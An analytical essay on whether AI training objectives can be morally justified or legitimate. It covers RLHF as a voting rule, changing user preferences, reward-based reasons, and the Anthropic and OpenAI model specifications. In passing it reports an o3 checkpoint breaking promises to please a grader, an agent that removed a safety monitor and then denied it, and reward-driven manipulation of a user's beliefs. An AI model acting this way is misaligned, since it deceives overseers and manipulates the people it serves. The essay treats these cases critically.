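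A moral theory can conflict with people's preferences too, and measurement won't show which is wrong. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) describes a driving program trained to follow utilitarianism, the theory that the right act produces the most well-being overall. After human feedback entered the training, the program became self-sacrificial and its true utility score fell, although the reward model's score had levelled off. Its accuracy recovered when the researchers removed the feedback. The paper attributes the change partly to noise in people's preferences and partly to the program's having learned ethics as people practise it. A utilitarian would say that the feedback corrupted the program, but a critic of utilitarianism could accept the same results and say that the feedback corrected it.

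Narrower premises are easier to defend. Almost everyone would agree that an assistant should format a woman's letter the way she likes if nobody else is affected. Much of what annotators judge, such as tone and length, is similar. The premise is plausible because the letter is hers to write, but that reason doesn't apply to a letter that threatens her neighbour.

### The specification trap

In *The Specification Trap*, Austin Spizzirri argues that the is-ought gap becomes much more serious when combined with two other problems. One is that values such as liberty and equality have no common scale. The other is that an AI system in wide use changes the world its designers had in mind when they specified its values. Suppose designers train an assistant to get a user's consent before it does anything important. Users may come to trust it so much that they agree to things they would once have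 refused. The assistant still gets explicit approval, but when the designers specified its values, they had no need to distinguish approval in general from approval free of manipulation.

Engineers have a partial remedy for each problem, and Spizzirri argues that the remedies undermine one another. Richer records of behaviour might bring a reward model closer to people's values, but if those values conflict, the records will not resolve the conflict they contain. Keeping several objectives separate takes the conflict into account, but the records cannot determine how much each objective should count. The objectives may also change meaning once the system is in use.

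Spizzirri says a specification becomes a trap when it stops changing in response to whatever it governs. Retraining a model every month only replaces one fixed target with another. He instead proposes an "open" system that continually revises its goals, and the concepts it uses to understand them, through its interactions with people.

An annotator's choice might come from a moral conviction, a whim or a misunderstanding. The paper treats this uncertainty as part of the is-ought gap, but it belongs to the separate problem of inferring what people want, which Armstrong and Mindermann studied. Solving that problem would not solve Hume's. Even if the company knew that every annotator had chosen A out of deep conviction, that fact about their convictions would not establish that A was right.

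On justification, the trap shows only that trainers need a normative premise. An open system needs one too, and *The Specification Trap* concedes that openness does not solve the is-ought gap. Tay kept adjusting to the people it talked to and got worse. Telling moral learning from corruption requires a standard, and the paper lists this among its unanswered questions. A specification also doesn't have to keep changing to be justified. For example, a rule against helping anyone poison a reservoir could stay the same for a century and still be justified.

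The consent example gives designers a practical reason to keep checking their premises, because a rule that worked when they adopted it may work badly in new cases. But they will see a problem in the case of the trusting users only if they already object to manipulation.

### What an informed person would want

Naturalists in ethics hold that facts about what is good are natural facts, which people can investigate much as they investigate nutrition. Railton defends such a view in *Moral Realism* (1986), though he doesn't think anyone can prove the link between facts and values. He starts with what is good for a person and then turns to what is morally right.

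*An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) explains the account with Railton's own example. Lonnie feels ill and wants milk, but clear liquids would help him more. If Lonnie were fully rational and knew everything about his body and his situation, he would want his actual self to want clear liquids. According to Railton, that makes clear liquids good for Lonnie, whatever he or anyone else now thinks.

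This gives the gambler's engineer a better premise than "give him what he chooses". The assistant should help the man do what he would want himself to do if he knew the odds and could foresee another ten years of betting. The engineer can gather evidence about this, for example from gamblers who have stopped and gamblers who haven't.

G. E. Moore objected to theories that identify goodness with something natural. *The Many Moral Realisms* explains that Moore's "naturalistic fallacy" is the attempt to define moral terms that are simple and unanalysable, as hedonists do when they say that goodness consists in pleasure. Kim and colleagues use the same phrase for Hume's point, which is about inferences rather than definitions. Skinner's claim that good things are positive reinforcers is open to Moore's objection, because someone can know that a drug reinforces and still sensibly ask whether it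 is good. Naturalists can reply that people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it is. This reply keeps Railton's identification possible, but he still has to show that it explains enough to be worth accepting.

#### Whether reinforcement supplies the ideal

In Railton's account, reinforcement can lead Lonnie to want what is good for him. He might happen to drink clear liquids when he is ill, feel better, and choose them the next time, until he comes to want them. This process is close to Thorndike's law of effect.

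But suppose brandy relieves his discomfort in five minutes and makes him much worse by morning. The quick relief would reinforce his drinking, and he might never connect the brandy with the bad mornings. A fully informed Lonnie would know about the connection and want his actual self not to drink brandy. He would also know about drinks the actual Lonnie has never tried, which therefore have never reinforced his behavior. The requirement of full information comes from Railton's theory, not from Lonnie's history of reinforcement.

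A longer history of reinforcement might teach Lonnie to avoid brandy, if he lived long enough and noticed the pattern. But a defender of reinforcement who calls the longer history a better guide already assumes that Lonnie's wants should take all the consequences into account.

#### Where justification stops

Railton also answers the charge that values are less well grounded than science. The philosopher A. J. Ayer wrote that people can argue about moral questions only if they presuppose some system of values. Railton replies that the same is true of scientific questions, because what it is rational for someone to believe depends partly on that person's ends. A rational person therefore need not accept even scientific claims on the evidence alone.

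Every justification ends at a premise that somebody accepts, so nobody should demand that the company prove its premise from no assumptions. But some premises are better than others, so the company can't conclude that its own is no worse than anyone else's. A slave-owner also accepts the premises he relies on. Most people who accept "do what the annotators choose" would drop it once they saw what it implied in a slave-owning society, whereas very few would drop "suffering is bad" after thinking about an example.

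Even a successful naturalist argument might fail to persuade the company to change its objective. Railton imagines a knave who understands that cheating is unjust and asks, "But what is that to me?" Railton accepts that such a person may be rational and have no reason to be just. On this view, a critic could show that a training objective is unjust without giving a company like the knave any reason to change it.

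#### Information that changes a person

Zhuang raises a problem about things a person values for their own sake. In one example, David is miserable in a foreign country and feels like turning on the radio, though only boring news is on. He doesn't know that there is a music festival near his flat. Whether going would be good for him depends on whether a fully informed David would want him to go.

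Zhuang considers three ways of settling this. If only the informed David can tell, the account seems to explain David's good by what David already thinks good. If David's present tastes settle it, his good depends on his present state of mind, which Railton wanted to avoid. If the tastes he would acquire with full information settle it, the actual David might not enjoy the festival.

The first difficulty is not decisive, because there can be a fact about what an informed David would want even if nobody else can discover it. The last is more troubling, because learning what it is like to love music may turn David into someone who loves it. It isn't clear why that man's wishes should decide how a man who doesn't love music spends his evening. Information usually improves people's preferences, but here it would have produced the very approval that is supposed to show that going is good.

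### Approval that the training produced

The residents of Skinner's Walden Two are content because their planners raised them to be. Their contentment counts for something, since a community of miserable people would be worse. But it is very weak evidence that the planners chose well, because residents raised this way would be content even if the planners had chosen badly.

That doesn't discredit every approval that training produces. A woman who is glad she learned to read may also owe her gladness to her schooling. But she can point to what reading lets her do, and many adults who never learned wish they had, so the case for literacy doesn't rest only on the approval of people whom schools taught to value it.

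#### Bob and the conspiracy theories

AI systems can produce approval of this kind while trying to satisfy people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts the mathematics of reinforcement learning to people whose preferences change. In its model, the reward for an action depends on the person's current outlook, and the system's actions can change that outlook.

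In one example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob does not want to see them, and rates the first at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at +100. Suppose that leaving him alone scores 0, and that the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them. Over three steps, conspiracy theories earn

−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

so the best policy is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise engagement over time have an objective much like this one.

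Consulting only the original Bob would protect him here. But if he had been a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, the system would try to keep him one, even if he later began to have doubts. Consulting only the final Bob is worse, because converting him is then worthwhile even over a single step. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to this approach, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

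The paper compares eight notions of what it would mean for a system to serve someone whose preferences change.

| Whose judgement counts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Pays the system to make her easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores her earlier objections |
| The person at the start | Can lock in her early preferences |
| The person as she would have become without the system | Gives up on helping her to improve on that course |
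| The person at each moment, with no influence on her preferences allowed | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| The person at the next step only | Makes the system less capable, and clickbait can still pay |
| One outlook chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every outlook she could come to have, all of which must rate the system at least as highly as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

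Carroll and colleagues find that each of these either risks undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious. Their examples are tiny, so they show that such failures are possible, not how common they are. But Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already knows everyone's preferences and how they change, so better data would not remove the difficulty. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

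They also observe that the same rewards can fit a different story. Suppose Bob cannot read and dreads lessons, so he rates the first at −100. After it he is delighted, and he rates each further lesson at +100. Most people would now think the system had helped him, though its calculation is exactly the same. The rewards therefore cannot show whether an influence was legitimate. To judge that, one has to know that lessons help Bob find out what is true while conspiracy theories mislead him, and care about the difference.

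### Rewards and reasons

A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against doing something. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) ask where such reasons could enter a reinforcement learner. In their example, someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner comes across a drowning child. The promise is a reason to keep going, but the danger to the child is a stronger reason to stop. The promise still helps to explain why the rescuer should apologise to the friend.

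One can call actions and policies good or bad, right or wrong, relative to a reward function. But a reason bears on an action, so it has to be found elsewhere in the system, and Knoks and Slavkovik consider the reward signal the best candidate. A reward of 98 for saving a child, for example, might count as a reason to save her. They see two problems with treating rewards as reasons. First, an action in a given situation usually gets only one number, although there may be several reasons for and against it. If the 98 is the sum of 100 for saving the child and −2 for breaking a promise, one can't tell from the total that a promise was involved. Second, reasons come in different kinds, such as promises and harms, while rewards are only numbers, which can always be added together.

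Giving the system a separate reward for each value helps with both problems. But Knoks and Slavkovik point out that one recent such design ranks its values in a fixed order. If safety ranks above keeping promises, the system will break a promise to testify at a murder trial in order to save a stranger from a grazed knee.

Calling a reward function ethical does not make it ethical. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss a toy problem from 2016, "Cake or Death", in which a program doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill three of them. It can ask a companion which is ethical. It gets a reward of 1 for baking if baking is ethical, or 3 for killing if killing is ethical. The best policy is to ask and then do whatever the companion says is ethical. Under that reward function, killing three people is morally right in one of the two cases.

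A designer can still have reasons for a reward. She might set a penalty of 100 for leaving a child in the water because the child would die. The penalty is her way of getting the program to act on that reason. A program trained with it might learn to recognise drowning children and to rescue them because they are drowning, much as the Sokoban program came to represent boxes and targets even though its reward was only a number.

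### Whether an optimiser can respond to norms

In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) argues that language models trained by RLHF cannot be governed by norms at all. She thinks a system governed by norms must treat some boundaries as absolute, so that no benefit can justify crossing them, and must be able to stop when it is about to cross one. She argues that RLHF rules out both abilities. It combines accuracy, politeness and safety into a single score, so the system will make a false statement that loses 100 points for accuracy if it gains 101 for pleasing the user. And because the system always moves to the highest-scoring output, it never simply stops.

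The argument assumes that how engineers train a system fixes how the finished system works. Sarma says so explicitly, describing the stages of RLHF as architectural commitments that nothing can reverse when the model is in use. But in the REINFORCE example, the finished policy consisted of two preferences and contained no reward to maximise. A language model in ordinary use likewise produces its answers without using the reward model. If refusing certain requests scored well in training, the model might have been left with a habit of refusing them whatever the apparent benefit.

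Sarma's own defence of human beings supports this objection. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, but she denies that this makes them optimisers who cannot respond to norms. She argues that people carry out their adaptations without calculating their reproductive success at every moment. Some of those adaptations let them override an impulse. If selection for one quantity can produce a creature that does not maximise it, training on one score might produce a system that does not maximise that score. Sarma would have to show that it cannot, and the fact that engineers used a single score is not enough to show this.

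She also cites evidence that current models give way under pressure, for instance by agreeing with a user's false statements or answering a harmful request once someone rewords it. The o3 checkpoint that broke its promises in 87% of runs when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task fits her description well. But people also flatter and break promises, and she counts their lapses as failures to use an ability they have, so the same behaviour cannot by itself prove that a model lacks the ability.

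Her first requirement may be too strict in any case. The rescuer who misses dinner weighs a promise against a life and breaks the promise. On Knoks and Slavkovik's account, this is an ordinary response to reasons, even though the promise was not an absolute boundary.

Suppose engineers trained a model to always refuse to help a debt collector threaten people. They could have used the same method to make it refuse to help debtors find a lawyer, and it might have held to that just as firmly. To tell which refusal is right, one has to consider how each affects the debtors.

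## Whether a fair procedure can give the objective authority

Debt collectors and debtors will probably disagree about what such a model should refuse, and philosophers haven't settled the question. A town whose residents disagree about a bridge can still decide whether to build it by a vote that the losing side accepts. Some writers on AI hope to give training objectives the same standing, called legitimacy. An objective is legitimate if the people subject to it have reason to accept it because of how it was chosen, even if some of them think it is mistaken.

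### Fair principles rather than true ones

Gabriel argued for this approach in 2020. He begins by doubting what he calls the simple thesis, that engineers can first work out how to make a machine follow values and then load whichever values they like. A training method may suit some moral theories better than others. Reinforcement learning and utilitarianism both maximise a total. But if patients have a right not to be experimented on without their consent, doctors may not override it just because enough other people would benefit. An engineer could penalise each violation, but a large enough gain would outweigh the penalty, as it did for the taxi.

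If Gabriel is right, engineers who postpone the moral questions may already have answered some of them by choosing a method. Someone still has to choose the values, and people disagree about morality. A company that encodes the theory it believes to be true imposes that theory on everyone who rejects it. Gabriel therefore thinks the main task is to find fair principles, which people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection.

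He considers three ways of finding them. One is to build on what different moral traditions already share, such as support for human rights. Another is to ask which principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, a device the philosopher John Rawls made famous. The last is to combine people's actual views, for example by voting.

An imagined choice can protect people who would lose an actual vote, but theorists have to work out what people would choose, and they can disagree. Rawls concluded that people ignorant of their own position would give priority to the worst off, while the economist John Harsanyi, using much the same device, concluded that they would choose utilitarianism. Counting actual votes avoids that dispute, but voters' prejudices can affect the result.

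### Standards for a role

People who disagree about how to live often agree about how a tax adviser should behave. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose training each AI system to meet standards suited to its social role, and letting everyone with a stake in that role negotiate the standards. They reject the goal of matching one system to the combined preferences of humanity, partly because people use AI for many different things. They also think the usual methods confuse two kinds of judgment. An annotator who picks the politer reply may be judging only its politeness, or may think it is the better reply overall.

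Suppose a schoolboy wants a tutoring program to write his essay and rates it higher when it does. A program trained to satisfy him would probably learn to write the essay. Under the role-based proposal, pupils, parents and teachers would first agree on what a tutor is for, and few of them would ask for one that does the homework. The boy might also agree that a tutor shouldn't do this if he were asked when he had no essay due.

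This is easier for a tutor than for a general-purpose chatbot, which has no single job. Tan and colleagues suggest that the chatbot should live up to the ideal of a good assistant, but people who share that ideal can still disagree about whether a good assistant helps a woman write a cruel letter to her sister.

The outcome of a negotiation also depends on who takes part and how much power they have. A collection agency can pay for a different program if it dislikes the terms, while a debtor can't choose which agency pursues her. Standards set by bargaining would therefore favour the agency. Tan and colleagues prefer contractualist methods, which look for standards that each person could reasonably accept. These methods would probably rule out threats, since debtors could reasonably object to them. But they require a judgment about which objections are reasonable, and the agency may also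 dispute that judgment.

### The voting rule inside RLHF

Companies that use RLHF already combine the views of people who disagree, though they seldom describe this as voting. The Bradley–Terry method treats disagreement among annotators as noise around a shared opinion. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, instead ask which voting rule the method amounts to. They use social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision.

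In a Borda count, each voter ranks the options, and an option gets one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. Here the voters are annotators and the options are answers.

| Annotators | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three who rank A, B, C | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Two who rank B, C, A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 |

A majority of three to two prefers A to both B and C, yet B wins the Borda count. A reward model fitted to all the pairwise choices also ranks B first, with a reward about 0.31 higher than A's and 1.55 higher than C's. It predicts that 58% of annotators will prefer B to A, but 60% prefer A.

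The reversal follows from the way the fitting works. The algorithm raises an answer's score when the model predicts too few wins for it, and lowers the score when the model predicts too many. At the best fit, every answer y satisfies

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average of P(y preferred to z)

where both averages run over all the answers z, and y counts as tying with itself. The right-hand side depends only on y's Borda points. The left-hand side is the same function of r(y) for every answer, and it rises as r(y) rises. An answer with more Borda points must therefore get a higher score.

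The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models generalise from a small sample of pairs, so they follow the Borda rule only approximately. Xing's example of inattentive annotators had a similar reversal, but it arose because the annotators had overlooked A's merits. Here it arises only because the five want different things.

B is a defensible winner because nobody ranks it last, while two of the five rank A last. According to Halpern and colleagues, the Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable, and its critics complain that it rewards blandness. A company that preferred majority rule could reduce each pair to the majority's verdict before fitting the reward model, and many do. Under this method, called the Copeland rule, A would come first because it wins two contests, while B wins one and C none. Reducing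 the pairs this way changes which answer the model learns to give, though an engineer might think of it as cleaning the data.

The result can also depend on which answers the language model wrote. Suppose it had produced a fourth answer, a clumsy paraphrase of A that all five annotators rank just below A. The Borda totals become 11 for A, 9 for B, 6 for the paraphrase and 4 for C. A now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many near-duplicates, and that the number of versions of an answer is weak evidence of how much people like it.

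The final stage of training can then turn a narrow lead into a large one. If the penalty for moving away from the starting model has a weight of 1, B's lead of 0.31 multiplies its odds against A by about 1.36. If the weight is 0.1, the same lead multiplies them by about 21. The finished model might hardly ever give the answer that three of the five annotators preferred.

A different voting rule would also have faults. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of conditions that all seem reasonable. But a town can debate its voting rule and explain the choice to the losers. Annotators who compare two answers at a time don't choose the Borda count, and few could know they are taking part in one.

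### How far people's wishes differ

The voting rule would matter little if people wanted the same things from AI. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries had written for an imaginary AI system. Truthfulness was the most common value, appearing in 49% of the instructions, followed by helpfulness and friendliness at 23% and politeness at 22%.

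Even the people who asked for truth meant different things by it. Some wanted expert consensus. Others wanted to hear all sides and make up their own minds, and a few wanted unpopular views that they thought political correctness had hidden. A chatbot that answered a question about vaccines with the expert consensus would disappoint many of the others.

People disagreed about some features. Of the 15% who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it. Of the 11% who mentioned safety restrictions, 65% favoured them and 23% opposed them, with some opponents calling them censorship.

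The low percentages probably exaggerate the disagreement. The answers averaged 40 words, so someone who left out politeness may still want it. The respondents were English-speaking crowdworkers. Two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately about which values the answers expressed. Direct contradictions between respondents are better evidence of disagreement. One respondent wanted to feel that she was talking to a real person, and another found the idea "very creepy", so no single default could suit both.

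Users could choose different settings, however. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people often distinguished what an AI system should do by default from what it should do on request. Asking people to choose between two answers can't capture that distinction. Each user can decide whether a chatbot tells jokes, so that question doesn't need a vote. Safety restrictions are harder to leave to each user, because someone who asks how to make a bomb isn't the only person affected by the answer.

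### Fair procedures with bad results

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that even if a company found a fair rule, consulted everybody and got a clear answer, the answer might still be bad. They cite estimates that roughly 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly, with majorities in some countries. In one survey, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. They direct the objection at Tan and colleagues, among others, because people with bad values can negotiate an agreement that endorses those values.

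Kazeev and Phan propose a floor that no amount of agreement could lower. An AI system should solve its user's problem competently, within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. People's differing values would shape its behaviour only above that floor. They answer critics who call the floor a Western preference by arguing that each part of it has an external benchmark. For example, one can check a forecast against what happens without asking what anyone would like to happen. They concede that committing to external benchmarks is itself a choice made within a tradition.

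A benchmark makes a standard measurable, but doesn't establish that the standard is right. The floor also permits some of the behaviour that Kazeev and Phan use to argue for it. By their count, hitting children at home is lawful in over 130 jurisdictions. A system could tell a parent in one of them how to do it while remaining accurate, honest and lawful, and if the parent wanted immediate obedience, the advice might also be competent. Kazeev and Phan would keep separate safety limits on answers that are lawful but harmful. Those limits are sensible, but setting them requires a judgment about which harms matter, which the benchmarks don't provide.

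Kazeev and Phan's objection defeats the claim that a fair procedure makes its result right. Defenders of fair procedures don't have to claim that, and Kazeev and Phan themselves distinguish the legitimacy of a process from the quality of the norms it produces. If a fair election produces a bad government, people who voted against it still have a reason to obey it while they campaign for the next election. A dictator's subjects lack that reason, even when the dictator issues a good law that they like.

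But a fair procedure gives people less reason to accept a result as the result gets worse. The Pennsylvania convention that voted to deny Black men the vote had no Black delegates, so its procedure was arguably unfair. Even if Black delegates had taken part and lost by the same margin, most people would still deny that Black Pennsylvanians had to accept the outcome. Many countries address this problem by preventing ordinary majorities from overriding basic rights. Somebody still has to decide which rights to protect and who may vote on everything else, and a vote cannot establish that everyone affected ought to have a say. A fair procedure can therefore settle many disputes about an objective, but it relies on some moral claims that people have to defend in other ways.

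### Objectives written down before training

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. Outsiders can read these and object to them, which is hard to do with a set of annotators' choices.

#### Claude's constitution

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. Sibarium (2026), in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*, describes it as an 84-page attempt to instil good judgment and ethical character instead of setting out a list of rules. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, was its main author. *Claude’s Constitution* credits many other people inside and outside the company, and several Claude models.

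The models' contributions may have improved the text, but their agreement with it is weak evidence that its values are good. Anthropic had published an earlier constitution in 2023 and had presumably trained those models to share much of its outlook, just as the residents of Walden Two were conditioned to be content with life there.

Anthropic calls the constitution the "final authority" on its vision for Claude's character. This authority is internal to the company, which aims to make all its other guidance and training consistent with the document. The constitution explains the company's intentions and its reasons for them, and *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) presents these explanations as an important part of the new approach. The constitution uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because the company expects Claude, which has learned from human writing, to reason with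 human concepts.

If the remark in Sibarium's title is correct and morality is not objective, the ethicists at Anthropic cannot defend the constitution by claiming to have discovered the moral truth. They would need a procedure that other people could accept even more. If morality is objective, the ethicists could still be wrong about it.

#### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI has published versions of its Model Spec since 2024. The company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone on staff may propose changes, dozens of people have written parts of the text, and a group drawn from different departments approves the final version. OpenAI intends the Spec mainly for human readers, so that they can tell whether a model's odd behaviour is a mistake or a policy.

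The company also explains why it doesn't just tell a capable model to be helpful and safe and let it work out the rest. A clever model can often do without detailed rules in mathematics, because there is a right answer to find, but on moral questions, OpenAI writes, "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make." With only that instruction, people would have nothing specific to debate, and the model would make the decisions.

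OpenAI describes benefiting humanity as its own goal, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. It wants them to follow a chain of command, in which OpenAI's firm rules come first, then the instructions of developers who build products with the model, and then those of users. If a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write one without demanding a moral justification. OpenAI says that training models to obey only the instructions it considers good for society would make the company a judge of morality on a vast scale. The chain of command reduces that role but doesn't remove it, because OpenAI still sets the firm rules. One of OpenAI's three stated aims for the Model Spec is to maintain its licence to operate.

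On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the reason for the change is that models increasingly have to use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developers.

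The new text takes a position on how much weight to give to what a better-informed person would want, the problem Railton's theory raised. Under the passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), a model should consider how a user might respond to overlooked facts or more time to think, and may raise these with the user. It must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. Under this rule, the gambler's assistant could tell him the odds and ask whether he wanted to block the betting site, but couldn't block it on the theory that he would later be grateful.

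That is a reasonable safeguard against a paternalistic machine, but it is also a contestable moral choice. A gambler's wife might prefer an assistant that intervened. Mowshowitz objects to a different choice, the company's removal of sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious. The company removed them as part of what it called retiring style guidance, but he thinks loving humanity is not a matter of style.

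#### How much say the public had

Both companies have asked outsiders for their views. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* mentions a pilot study of an earlier version of the spec with more than 1,000 users. OpenAI also collects comments through feedback forms and says that many changes have come from the public. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked people where they disagreed with the balance it had struck when it released the October version.

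In 2023 Anthropic helped run an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found no later attempt to include members of the public from other countries in writing a constitution. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes a much larger survey, in which 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries said what they wanted from AI. Many wanted more time for life outside work. Such answers may help a company decide what to build, but they don't give users a vote on what Claude should refuse.

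These exercises resemble Wolf's social validity, in which practitioners ask the people affected and then decide for themselves what to do. Users who dislike the decision can switch to another company's chatbot, but a debtor who receives a letter written by somebody else's chatbot has no such choice. A survey of users wouldn't include her unless she was also a user.

The documents still have a better claim to legitimacy than a voting rule that nobody noticed. Kazeev and Phan observe that training on combined preferences in practice means training on those of whichever annotators a company happened to pay. A published text lets anyone see what the company has chosen and argue for a change. Anyone may also copy and reuse OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) and Anthropic's constitution, so a rival company or a government could adopt the parts it accepts and rewrite the rest. But permission to copy the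 text doesn't give anyone a say in how OpenAI trains its own models.

### What reinforcement does once the text exists

A written objective doesn't train a model by itself. A grader, such as a second language model, has to apply it to the model's answers. The text specifies the objective, and reinforcement is one way to get the model to behave accordingly.

The text rarely determines every choice the grader makes. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), Caputo compares an AI system to a judge, who must apply general rules to cases lawmakers did not foresee. Suppose a healthy woman asks for a plan to fast for five days. One grader might cite harm minimisation and prefer a refusal, while another might cite human agency and prefer an answer that explains the risks and gives her the plan. Both would be applying the Model Spec, but their preferences would train the model to behave differently.

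Examples in the text can narrow the grader's discretion, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. Where no example applies, the people who build the grader decide, perhaps without noticing. A judge usually publishes her reasons for deciding a hard case, and the losing side can often appeal. A grader may return only a number, without the people affected ever learning that a hard case was decided.

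Training can also fail to produce the behaviour the text describes. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Training lags behind changes to the text and sometimes accidentally teaches the wrong thing. It also cannot cover every situation, so goal misgeneralisation remains possible. Constantin notes that a week before the October update, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so, though the company had long asked its models to be honest.

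OpenAI measures the gap with test scenarios that cover as much of the Spec as possible, and reports that newer models comply more often. As with o3's promises, researchers cannot tell from a good score why a model complies. OpenAI and Anthropic both hope that models will learn the rules and the reasons for them. Researchers could check this by adapting the test that Højmark and colleagues used on o3 so that the grader's supposed preferences conflict with the reasons in the text.
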